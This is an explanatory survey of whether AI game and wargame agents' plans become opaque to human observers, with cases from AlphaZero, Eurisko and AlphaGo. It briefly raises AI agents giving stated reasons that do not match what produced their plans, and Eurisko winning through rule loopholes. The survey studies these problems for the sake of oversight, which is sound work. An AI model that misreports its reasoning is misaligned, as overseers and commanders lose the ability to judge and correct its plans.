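# Whether AI strategic planning could become opaque to human observers in games and military simulations

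## Strategic games, wargames and the AI agents that play them

Computer programs now beat the strongest human players at many strategy games, and armed forces have begun to try AI in their planning. These developments raise the question of whether people who play against such a program, or rely on its advice, can still follow what it is doing. The programs discussed here are agents, which means they observe a situation and choose actions in it. A plan is a sequence of actions, including responses to what others do, that an agent or a person chooses to reach a goal.

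Opacity becomes a practical problem when an AI agent proposes a plan that looks wrong to every expert and someone has to decide whether to follow it. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), an essay by a US Army War College professor and a serving officer, compares this situation with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863. The Union general Ulysses Grant wanted to march his army deep into enemy territory and abandon its supply lines. His subordinate William Sherman predicted defeat because the plan contradicted everything officers of the time believed about supply. Sherman followed orders anyway, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to put commanders in Sherman's position, and they cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake.

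The comparison uses a strange plan that worked. A reckless plan would have looked much the same to Sherman beforehand, and he relied on knowing and trusting Grant. Nobody knows a new program in that way. Refusing the plan is not obviously safe either because, as Hill and Blair stress, the enemy may be taking advice from an AI too. The situation is plausible, since Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the US Army has experimented for several years with generative AI, which produces text on request, in planning events and command exercises.

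But much of the evidence about what machine plans look like comes from games, and how much an observer can follow varies from game to game.

### Games and what the players know

In a strategic game, each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. Chess and Go are games of perfect information, which means the whole position is visible on the board. An observer judging a move therefore has, in principle, all the information the player had.

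Poker and Stratego have hidden information, meaning some players know things that others do not. In Stratego, a board game that resembles a military version of chess, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), a Texas hold'em player can hold 1,326 different hands, while the pieces in Stratego can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways.

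Hidden information also changes what makes a move good. If a Stratego player advances a weak piece as if it were strong, whether the bluff is wise depends on how often that player would have made the same advance with a strong piece, because that frequency determines what the opponent ought to believe. The worth of a move therefore depends partly on what the player would have done in situations that never arose. Good players deal with this by using a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses at random between actions with fixed probabilities. Someone who watches a single game sees only one draw from those probabilities.

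The number of players also matters. When two players have directly opposed interests, each has a strategy, possibly a mixed one, that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. With three or more players there is in general no such guarantee, and players can form alliances. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) studies an online game in which players grow armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base. The same rules cover duels, teams of two and free-for-all play, though the paper's agent learned only the duel. In free-for-all play, a player who captures a rival's base takes all of the rival's territory and half of the army, so an attack on one neighbour changes the balance with everyone else. The card game Hanabi, by contrast, is fully cooperative, and its players can see everyone's cards except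 their own and share a limited supply of hints.

### Wargames and combat simulations

The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a beginner's guide from NATO Allied Command Transformation that is not official NATO doctrine, defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences, without real harm if they fail. Something has to make the decisions difficult, such as an active enemy, scarce resources or missing information. A wargame also needs adjudication, which means working out what each decision leads to. An expert umpire, a rulebook or a computer can do this.

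The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes a Royal Navy unit that used games between 1942 and 1945 to work out tactics against submarine attacks on convoys. Players acting as escort commanders watched through a screen that limited their view to roughly what they would have known at sea, and the umpires hid the submarines' tracks from them. The games led to the theory, which proved correct, that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy. The US Navy's Naval Postgraduate School calls this type of game a closed game, meaning that participants get only the information they could reasonably expect in reality.

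A combat simulation differs from a wargame, although wargames often contain one. A model represents some system, such as an air defence network, and a simulation runs the model forward in time. A simulation may determine who wins a battle within a wargame, but the UK Ministry of Defence insists that the simulation is not itself the wargame, because players' decisions drive a wargame. Analysts don't have to wait for players when they run a simulation alone, so they can run it repeatedly with different inputs and collect numerical results.

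The Defense Department uses wargames to explore complex problems and to inform decisions about concepts, capabilities and plans, and uses modelling and simulation for more quantitative results, according to *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. One Navy logistics game that the auditors watched in 2022 had over 200 participants from more than 40 organisations. Both handbooks warn against reading wargames as forecasts. Players choose differently each time, so nobody can reproduce a wargame exactly, and a single run can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable.

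NATO Allied Command Transformation also requires the players to be human. Its handbook classes an event as computer or simulation-assisted analysis if an automated system makes the decisions. Researchers who use AI players tend to call these events wargames anyway, using the word for any simulated conflict in which players, human or not, make decisions and face the consequences. The narrower definition is still useful because analysts learn from a human wargame partly by having the players explain their decisions. When programs replace the players, it is not clear whether there will be explanations or how much analysts could learn from them.

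### Agents that learn by playing themselves

*Diversifying AI* (2023) describes reinforcement learning in chess as an agent learning which actions to take in which situations to maximise a numerical reward: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The reward does not depend on whether a person could follow the play.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described the agent AlphaZero, whose design is still a good way into the subject. At its centre is a neural network, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The input is a board position *s*, and there are two outputs:

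(**p**, *v*) = *f*_θ(*s*)

Here θ stands for the parameters. The first output, **p**, gives a probability for each possible move. This is a policy, which is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of several actions, in each situation. The second output, *v*, is a value estimate, which is the result the network predicts from that position on the scale from −1 to 1.

AlphaZero searches through possible futures before choosing a move, rather than simply playing the one its policy rates most likely. The current position is the root of a tree, and each possible move or reply leads to a new position. The program simulates many lines of play down this tree. At every fork it favours moves that the policy rates as likely, that have led to good value estimates so far, and that it has not yet tried often. It then turns the number of visits to each first move into a new set of probabilities,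 **π**, and uses those to choose.

Training takes the form of self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. AlphaZero starts from random parameters, with the rules of the game and no human examples, and plays both sides. When a game ends with result *z*, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

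The first term pulls the value estimate towards the game's outcome, the second pulls the policy towards the move probabilities from the search, and the third only keeps the parameters from growing large. The next games use the improved network, which improves the search and so gives the network better move probabilities to imitate.

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second. In its match against the leading program Stockfish, it had a minute per move, enough to examine nearly five million positions for a single decision. An engineer could in principle save all of them, but nobody could read the whole file, and it would contain only positions, probabilities, values and visit counts, with no explanation in words for the move.

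Some agents play without any such tree. The Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues samples each action from probabilities that its network computes from a partial view of the board and a memory of earlier views. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value estimate, and less likely if it turned out worse. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Any looking ahead happens inside the network, so observers don't have even an unreadable record of any futures it considered.

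To search ahead in a game with hidden information, an agent also needs a way to estimate what is hidden, because it cannot play forward from an unknown position. Ataraxos, the Stratego agent of Sokota and colleagues, uses a second network to generate likely identities for the opponent's concealed pieces. It plays candidate moves forward under each of these guesses and adjusts its policy for the current move by comparing the results. Ataraxos won a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

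All of this depends on having a simulator to practise in. Straka and colleagues built one that can advance more than 40 million game turns per second, and when they replayed 10,000 real games in it, every cell matched on every turn. Sokota and colleagues claim practical promise for their methods only where people can build fast, accurate simulators. This is fairly easy for a board game, because the rules define the game completely. No one can replay 10,000 wars to check a combat simulation, and an agent that learns to win in one may not have learned to fight a real war.

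### Language models in a player's seat

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to produce more text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer surrounds it with software that describes the situation in words, assigns the model a role, lists the rules and options, and carries out the action given in the model's reply. *A Survey on Game Playing Agents and Large Models* (2024) describes the usual additions, including a memory of past events and a step in which the model reviews its earlier play. Such an agent can play a game without having practised it, by drawing on its instructions and on what its training text contained about strategy.

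In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated a nuclear crisis in which a model plays a national leader and each turn has three steps. The model first writes a reflection on the situation and the opponent's intentions. It then forecasts the opponent's next action and gives a confidence level. Finally, it chooses a public signal, which declares an intention, and the private action it will actually take, which may differ from the signal. The model receives the options, which range from surrender to nuclear launch, as verbal descriptions without numbers to rank them. The other side goes through the same steps at the same time.

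In CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, three commentators, one of whom works for the company Scale AI, propose using language models in place of players who are hard to recruit, such as busy generals or Chinese and Russian nationals with ties to their governments.

A language-model agent can write text about why it acts. This stated reasoning is far easier to read than the visit counts in AlphaZero's search tree, but it may not be an accurate record of what produced the action.

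### Who is watching, and what they can see

An observer is a person who must follow or judge a plan. How much of the plan they can follow depends heavily on their position.

An opponent sees only a player's moves, and only some of those when the game hides information. A Generals.io player sees the cells they own and the ones next to them, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army. A good player can guess from those totals whether the enemy is expanding or saving up for an attack. In Payne's simulated crises, the other side sees the signal and the action but not the reflection behind them.

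Analysts usually study a game after it ends and have much more to work with. They get the full log of both sides' moves, and perhaps the search records or the stated reasoning, which ran to about 780,000 words in Payne's 21 games. Unlike analysts of human wargames, they can also give the program the same position again, or change one detail and see whether its choice changes.

A commander has to decide before anyone knows how the plan will turn out, and often sees only a finished recommendation. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a US national security magazine, a planning team normally analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, compares them and recommends one. An AI's contribution may reach the commander only after passing through that process. Another contributor to the magazine reports seeing staffs act as if a coherent AI recommendation could replace a decision,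 and wants them to show commanders where the AI's framing of the problem fails.

An overseer, who may be a developer, a tester or a regulator, is responsible for deciding whether the agent should be in use at all. Some overseers can study the numbers inside the network as it plays, which is the kind of access that *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) relied on. This access is only a starting point for understanding, because even the fairly small Generals.io network has over 15 million parameters. Many overseers don't have it. An army that rents a commercial language model over the internet can typically only send and receive text, so its overseer may see no more than the analyst does.

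## What it means for a plan to be opaque

An observer can fail to follow a plan in more than one way. A player who loses to an absurd-looking move and a commander who cannot tell whether a sensible-looking recommendation is any good might both call the plan opaque. An explanation could satisfy the player and do little for the commander. The word has four senses that need separate names:

- An *unforeseen* plan is one that the observer gave little or no chance before the agent carried it out.
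- An *unexplained* plan is one whose merit the observer cannot account for even after seeing it.
- A *misreported* plan comes with stated reasons that are not the ones that produced it.
- An *uncheckable* plan is one whose quality the observer cannot establish by any available test.

Three of these depend on who the observer is, what they know and how much time they have. Whether a plan is misreported depends on the agent, although an observer can only find out with enough access.

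### Cases that separate the four senses

Suppose a convoy commander tosses a coin every night for ten nights to choose between two roads. An enemy scout should give any particular ten-night schedule a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the scout cannot foresee which one will come up. The plan is otherwise easy to understand. The commander randomises, as players using mixed strategies do, so that the enemy cannot know where to lie in wait, and anyone can work out that an ambush on one road will miss the convoy about half the time.

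A complete chess endgame table has the opposite problem. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) describe a program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in Toronto in 1977, which played the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had used a computer to work backwards through all of the roughly four million positions and store the best move for each. Anyone with a copy of the table can look up every move in advance. The table contains no reasons for the moves, so it cannot give false ones. People can also check the table by building a second one from scratch and comparing the two, which Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, say is the only known way to validate it.

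Nobody could explain the moves Thompson's program made when it defended a king and rook against a king and queen. The side with the queen can force a win from all but a few starting positions, and chess masters ordinarily manage it against any human opponent. At Toronto, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against the program and failed to win after many attempts, although every position they faced was winning. Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this endgame, because the rook needs protection, but the program did so repeatedly. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind this, and Thompson could tell them only that the moves were in the program's table.

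The two masters did not have the table in front of them, and they neither foresaw the moves nor understood the reasons for them. A copy would have shown them the moves but not the reasons. Time to study such a table can help a person understand it. The endgame scholar A. J. Roycroft studied a similar table for two bishops against a knight, and according to Michie and Hayes-Michie, later tests showed that he had mastered part of it. Commanders seldom have that much time, and Hill and Blair argue that time pressure in war makes it unrealistic to expect anyone to work through a complex explanation from an AI.

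A planner can also give a false account of where a plan came from, even when the plan is otherwise clear. A staff officer might recommend the obvious road and say he chose it because it is the shortest, when he actually chose it because he had last year's paperwork for it. His colleagues expected the choice, can see its merits, and can drive the road to test it. Hill and Blair fear that an AI could similarly invent a comforting explanation after the event, which they compare to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents.

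A deterrence plan can be opaque only in that nobody can check whether it worked. A government stations troops on a border, as everyone expected, and honestly says they are there to discourage an attack. If no attack comes, nobody can tell whether the troops prevented it or the neighbour never meant to attack.

Grant's Vicksburg plan is harder to classify because its opacity changed over time. Beforehand, Sherman would probably have thought a competent general unlikely to choose it. When he learned of the plan, he still could not see its merit. He thought an enemy would gladly manoeuvre for a year to get Grant into such a position. The only way he could test the plan was to carry it out. After Vicksburg fell, officers could explain it in ordinary military terms: an army that takes its food from the country it crosses has no supply line for the enemy to cut.

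Hill and Blair propose that the more creative an AI's strategy is, the less immediately comprehensible it will be to commanders. Vicksburg fits that claim only because of the word "immediately". The endgame table is a harder case because Berliner and Day saw the moves and their results but still did not know the reasons for the moves.

### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British researcher in machine intelligence, thought the trouble with Thompson's table was an example of a general problem. A program can find a good move by looking it up, which takes a great deal of memory and almost no calculation, or by working it out, which takes a great deal of calculation and almost no memory. Thompson also wrote a chess program, Belle, that worked out its moves by examining several million possible future positions for each one. Michie and Johnston estimated that Belle could beat 499 out of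 every 500 chess players.

*From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, sets out Michie's distinction between a method that people can understand and one that they can carry out. A program that searches the whole chess endgame is easy to understand because it contains little more than the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one side is bad for the other, but no person could carry out the search. Anyone could look up a move in a printed table of endgame positions, but the entry wouldn't explain why the move is good.

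Michie called the band between these extremes the human window. A method falls inside it if it needs neither more stored data nor more calculation than a person can manage. The method must also represent its information in concepts that people recognise, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Michie and Johnston estimated that a person can hold about seven items in short-term memory and make about 18 mental discriminations a second, though either figure could be off by around 50 per cent. AlphaZero, by comparison, examined 80,000 chess positions a second.

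A programmer can approach the window from either side. Starting from the table, they can group together positions that call for the same move and replace each group with a rule about the features those positions share. Starting from the search, they can divide the endgame into stages, each with its own goal. This second method saves an enormous amount of calculation. If there are *b* options at each turn and the game lasts *d* turns, the full tree contains *b*^*d* lines of play. Dividing it into *k* equal stages leaves about

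*k* × *b*^(*d*/*k*)

A planner with ten options on each of twelve turns has a trillion possible sequences of moves to consider. Dividing the plan into four stages of three turns reduces this to 1,000 sequences per stage, or 4,000 in total. This works only if the planner knows good intermediate goals, which are also what a chess master would offer as an explanation.

Van Emden and Vellino suggest that economic pressure might favour understandable programs. In an idealised market, the cheapest computer able to play the queen-against-rook endgame perfectly would use a method between pure lookup and pure calculation, because pure lookup wastes memory and pure calculation wastes computation. They concede that this pressure no longer exists for queen against rook, since even the cheapest computers can now hold the whole lookup table. Michie and Johnston had instead expected economic pressure to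 favour programs that use the machine efficiently and that nobody can follow.

The full game of chess has an estimated 10^50 positions, too many to store in a table, so some compression is necessary. But the compression need not produce human concepts. AlphaZero's network compresses a great deal of experience into parameters that people cannot read as rules. It is unclear where such a network belongs on Michie's scale, and van Emden and Vellino say they do not know how to convert between neural networks and ordinary programs in bytes and processor cycles.

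Michie's worry was supervision. He and Johnston imagine two people in charge of an automated factory, transport network or defence system that suddenly does the equivalent of separating its king and rook. The supervisors have to decide whether the system is malfunctioning, and it cannot help them. Something like this happened at a Dutch steel mill in the 1970s. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators could not understand what the rolling line was doing under computer control and were tempted to intervene when the computer was right. They then learned to stand back, but did so even when they should have intervened. The mill's output fell below that of plants with older controls.

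The steel mill is imperfect evidence for the human window, because its designers had also enclosed the path of the steel so that operators could not see it. Some of the trouble came from this missing information and might have arisen even with a very simple control program.

Michie and Johnston wanted designers to give up some performance in return for systems whose decisions people could question and overrule. They made an exception for jobs of low or middling complexity, such as scheduling, where they thought a black box did no harm. They had little doubt that the machines of the 1990s would become unusable if designers carried on as before. That forecast was wrong, and people have gone on using computer systems that no single person understands. Giving up performance is also harder to accept in a contest than in a factory, because an opponent may not do the same.

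Some problems may have no method inside the window. Michie and Hayes-Michie, in their report for the US Army Research Institute, called these problems ultra-complex and tried to study one, the endgame of queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves, the longest in the table, and asked them to describe its phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem had awed the grandmasters, but those who didn't reply may have had other reasons. Roycroft's partial mastery of the bishops-against-knight endgame is better evidence because it was tested.

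The two researchers hoped that machine learning could supply the missing concepts. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) had already listed intelligibility to the user as a goal for learning programs, alongside accurate and cheap information. By 1988 his colleague Muggleton had a program, Cigol, that could propose new concepts from examples. Given two chess positions that were illegal because the kings stood diagonally next to each other, it proposed a new relation between the kings' rank numbers. The user recognised the relation and named it "adjacent". This problem was far easier than the queen against two bishops, and it still needed a person who already had the concept.

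### Predicting the result without the moves

An observer who cannot follow a plan may still be able to predict its outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will reach the airport. His second example is a chess game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to guess different moves for the two men, but his belief that Kasparov is stronger amounts to a prediction that the final position will be a win for Kasparov.

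Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The more capable an observer thinks an agent is, the less confident they are about its exact actions and the more confident they are about the result. A weaker player cannot predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, because anyone who could do so could play just as well by making the predicted moves.

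A companion entry, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, adds the qualification "without machine aid". This matters for an overseer, who may be able to run a copy of the agent on the same position and see its move beforehand. If the agent has no random element, or the overseer can reproduce the randomness, the overseer can predict the move but may still be unable to explain it.

Arbital supports the second half of the idea with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. A beginner facing 20 legal moves might give each one 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the forecasts of the result are very different. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the observer should expect to do worse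 than before, because the program has probably found something good that they missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one. The observer's confidence in Deep Blue therefore comes from knowing how it chooses its moves, which the list of probabilities does not include.

A surprising move is not by itself a sign of strength. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, but can be expected to lose. Someone who sees a strange move from an unfamiliar agent therefore needs other evidence, such as its past results, to judge whether the agent is strong. Even a good record can mislead. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, an article from the Future of Life Institute cautioned that a machine's play can be partly superhuman and still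 flawed.

Another commenter, replying to *Belief in Intelligence*, objected that there is nothing remarkable about predicting a result without the steps. The owner of a thermostat set to 20°C can predict the temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. The objection seems right, and it makes the idea more useful to an overseer. Evidence that a system reaches its goal across the conditions it will meet justifies confidence in the result, whether or not the system is cleverer than the observer. A thermostat's owner can collect that evidence over a winter, but for a military planner it would have to cover conditions that include an enemy trying to make the plan fail.

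An overseer can often predict a system's limits as well as its results. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a beginner playing a powerful chess program. The beginner cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. The beginner can tell this from what the program is connected to, without understanding chess.

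A prediction of the result covers only what the goal includes, though. AlphaZero received the same reward for a win whether or not it lost its queen, so someone who knew only that it would probably win could not say which pieces it would lose. Lost pieces don't matter once a chess game is won, but a commander who knows that a planning agent reliably wins its simulated battles has learned very little about casualties, damage to towns or the risk of a wider war, unless the designers included those in the goal.

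### Legibility, predictability and surprise in bits

Roboticists who want people to work safely beside machines distinguish two properties of a movement. It is legible if someone watching can infer the goal from the first few actions. It is predictable if the actions match what someone who already knows the goal would expect. Both can be written as conditional probabilities, with *G* for the goal and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the actions:

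legibility: *P*(*G* | *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) is high when *k* is small

predictability: *P*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ | *G*) is high

An action can score well on one of these quantities and badly on the other. Suppose a convoy is bound for either a northern or a southern depot, and a scout thinks the two equally likely. A main road serves both depots. The scout expects a northbound convoy to take it 90 per cent of the time and a side lane 10 per cent of the time, while a southbound convoy would take the lane only 1 per cent of the time. The main road is the predictable choice for a northbound convoy, but if the scout sees the convoy take it, he is only 48 per cent confident that it is going north. Seeing it take the much less predictable lane would make him 91 per cent confident.

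Chess programs are an extreme case. Everyone knows the program's goal before the first move, so its play can be completely legible in this sense and still very hard to predict. In war, a commander generally wants a plan to be legible to their own side but not to the enemy, which is one reason an agent trained only to beat opponents has no particular incentive to be easy to read.

Observers can also put a number on how unforeseen an action was. If an observer gave action *a* the probability *P*(*a*) beforehand, their surprise at seeing it is

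*S*(*a*) = −log₂ *P*(*a*)

and the unit is the bit. An action with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, one with a probability of 5 per cent carries 4.3 bits, and one that the observer was sure of carries none. Surprise adds up over a sequence, provided that each probability takes account of the actions so far. The convoy commander's ten coin tosses come to 10 bits.

The probabilities can be estimated from past games. A writer on the chess site Lichess measured surprise in a tournament's openings by using how often masters had previously played each move as its probability. This is convenient, but a new move gets a probability of zero and therefore infinite surprise, so anyone using past games has to reserve some probability for untried moves.

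The number of bits of surprise also depends on the observer. A beginner who gives each of 20 possible moves a 5 per cent chance registers 4.3 bits for any of them. A master might give the standard move 80 per cent and a bizarre one 0.1 per cent, and so register 0.3 bits for the first and 10 bits for the second. The master is usually far less surprised than the beginner, but much more surprised by the bizarre move. A researcher can check whether the master was overconfident by comparing their average surprise over many moves with the average that their own probabilities implied. Commenters on *Expected Creative Surprises* describe this test, in which an observer who is more surprised than they expected to be was overconfident.

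The measure captures opacity only in the sense of being unforeseen. If observers gave a blunder and a brilliant move each a probability of 0.1 per cent, both score about 10 bits, whether or not anyone can explain or check them. Researchers need to collect the probabilities before the agent acts, because people who know what happened tend to overestimate the probability they would have given it beforehand.

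## Moves and plans that human experts did not foresee

Researchers rarely collect experts' forecasts before an agent acts, so for most of the famous cases the only evidence of surprise is what people said during the game or afterward. Essayists often repeat those remarks loosely, so the original sources are worth checking. The cases are also famous because they are striking. People seldom retell the thousands of machine moves that a club player would have guessed, so a list of memorable moves cannot show how often agents surprise experts.

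### Eurisko's fleets

In July 1981 players of Traveller, a science-fiction game, met in San Mateo, California, for a tournament called Trillion Credit Squadron. Each entrant followed more than a hundred pages of rules to design a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, and the fleets then fought a six-round knockout. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University who had never played the game or seen anyone play it, won with a fleet that his program Eurisko had helped to design.

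*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a long cycle of simulated battles. The program changed a fleet, simulated a fight, and looked for differences between winner and loser that might explain the result. It turned these differences into general design rules, checked the rules against earlier battles, and used the ones that held up to guide the next change. Lenat's starting fleet had about twenty large, fairly fast ships, each carrying one enormous gun. Most of the other entrants brought similar fleets, and the game's designers had concluded from a mathematical model that about twenty giant ships was the best possible fleet. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. By the end, the fleet had grown to 96 ships, 75 of them copies of one slow, heavily armoured design with only small weapons.

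In a typical tournament battle, the opponent's 20 ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. Although Eurisko lost more ships, it still had 81 against the opponent's 15. Three exchanges later, it had 46 against 1. Most opponents realized they would lose and resigned.

The fleet also contained some ships that looked pointless. One type was tiny and so agile that ordinary weapons could not hit it. Eurisko found this design by accident, when a lifeboat outlasted the rest of a hopeless fleet, surviving round after round of a simulated battle. The rules let a player withdraw damaged ships for repair while another ship held the front line, so a player with an unhittable ship could restart a losing battle indefinitely. Another type was there only to destroy such lifeboats in case an opponent had thought of them too, but no opponent had.

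According to Lenat, experienced players jeered at Eurisko's fleet because it had almost no large weapons. The better-known version, that the other contestants "laughed at it, then lost to it", comes from K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, as quoted by a Traveller player in an archived mailing-list discussion, *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*. Lenat also mentions that a similar though less extreme fleet took second place, so at least one other entrant had reached the main idea without Eurisko. Retellings tend to leave this out. Drexler's phrase "national champion" is also generous, since a hobbyist's blog, Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), lists two other Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments that year, with different winners and no play-off.

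Most of the experts did not foresee Eurisko's fleet, but Lenat could explain why it worked. It succeeded largely by exploiting loopholes in the rules. For example, each hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on them, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat doubted that much of this applied to real navies.

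Eurisko stored its lessons as rules that Lenat could read, but these could still give the wrong reason. Energy guns did badly in the simulations because it was easy to buy enough armour to stop them. The program instead concluded that a weapon that cannot hit at one of the ranges, in this case long range, is not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought the rule was a good one anyway, but anyone who relied on it to understand why energy guns failed would have been misled, much as they would be by a misreported plan.

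It is unclear how much of the plan was Eurisko's. About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat read the output, deleted rules he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, but insisted that the program had come up with all the unusual designs. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum thread, suggests that the victory may owe more to the game than to Eurisko. The choice of fleet largely settles each battle, so anyone who simulated enough battles on a computer might have won. A rerun could test this. Someone has found old source code for Lenat's programs in public archives, but *Found*, the forum post announcing the discovery, puts a question mark after the Traveller part.

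For 1982 the organisers changed the rules to remove the oddities that Eurisko had exploited, and Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Eurisko kept one general lesson, that the best design was usually nearly but not quite extreme, and this time most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. Players jeered again, by Lenat's account, and the fleet won again. The players had had a year to think about the first fleet, but knowing how that plan worked had not helped them foresee the second. Lenat stayed away in 1983 because, he told Johnson, the organisers had said they would end the tournaments if he won again.

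### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

The standard example of an unforeseen move is from the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. On move 37, AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the right-hand side. Players call this a shoulder hit and often use it to press an opponent down towards the edge, normally from the fourth line. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, where it seems to concede too much territory.

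When AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol, Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else. A contributor to *What was so great about Move 37*, a forum discussion, takes this to mean that Redmond thought someone had entered the move wrongly. Redmond later said in the American Go E-Journal that the move "really took me by surprise". Lee took unusually long to reply to the move. He later said "Surely, AlphaGo is creative" in the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, and Google DeepMind quotes the remark on its page about the program.

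Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to an earlier AlphaGo, told *Wired* of AlphaGo's move 37, "It's not a human move." The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016) reprints the passage, in which he at first finds the move odd and then repeatedly calls it beautiful. Writers who quote only the famous line make him sound more baffled than he was. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) reprints better evidence of bafflement from the same *Wired* article, which reports that the commentators could not begin to judge whether the move was any good. Some later retellings misplace the stone. The web page *Move 37* puts it at K10, the centre of the board, but the game record has it at P10.

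Google, DeepMind's owner, wrote after the match that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. In bits of surprise, that is

−log₂(1/10,000) ≈ 13.3

The board had 325 empty points, so someone choosing among them at random would have been about 30 times more likely to pick this one. The figure came from a single model trained on games that strong players had played on an internet server, although *Move 37* claims that it holds "under any human model". Nobody had asked a panel of professionals to estimate the probability beforehand.

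The same figure helps explain how AlphaGo came to play move 37. According to Redmond, one of the programmers looked in the program's files and found that the move had been on the edge of its search. AlphaGo searched in much the same way as AlphaZero later did, except that its first estimates came from imitating strong human players. It chose move 37 based on the results of its search, which differed from those estimates.

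Some of AlphaGo's other puzzling moves had a simpler explanation, and they look much less strange to an observer who knows what it was trained to do. Late in the same game it played moves that seemed to throw points away, and commentators took move 167 for a blatant mistake. They were judging the moves by the margin of victory, but DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to maximise the probability of winning. It would therefore choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty.

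Professionals also came to understand much of AlphaGo's play over the following year. Google DeepMind (2017) explained AlphaGo's innovations in ordinary Go terms. In one, AlphaGo lets the opponent build a powerful wall of stones, takes territory in exchange, and then plays as if the wall were worth less than it looks. DeepMind reported that Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, had used this line of play in a tournament game and won.

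Later analysis also supports Move 37. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), from the Go analysis site AI Sensei, reviews the game with KataGo, a later program that would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played on the same point. KataGo's agreement is decent evidence that the move was good, but not much of an explanation, because players can't apply it to a different position. Experts can say what the stone does, but they may still need a program to establish that it was better than the ordinary alternatives.

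Lee's only win, in game four, depended on a move that AlphaGo had not predicted. Google gives his move 78 the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and professionals named it "God's Touch". But Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond reviewed the game carefully and was convinced the move didn't work. AlphaGo had answered it with a fatal mistake, and senior members of the DeepMind team were still trying to understand why. A researcher told the University of Toronto that it was hard to identify exactly which weakness had led to the loss.

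The two most famous moves of the match both score 13.3 bits. One was good, but the other, if Redmond was right, was unsound and won because it led the opponent into positions it played badly. People have since deliberately used this kind of odd play to beat much stronger Go programs.

### AlphaZero's chess

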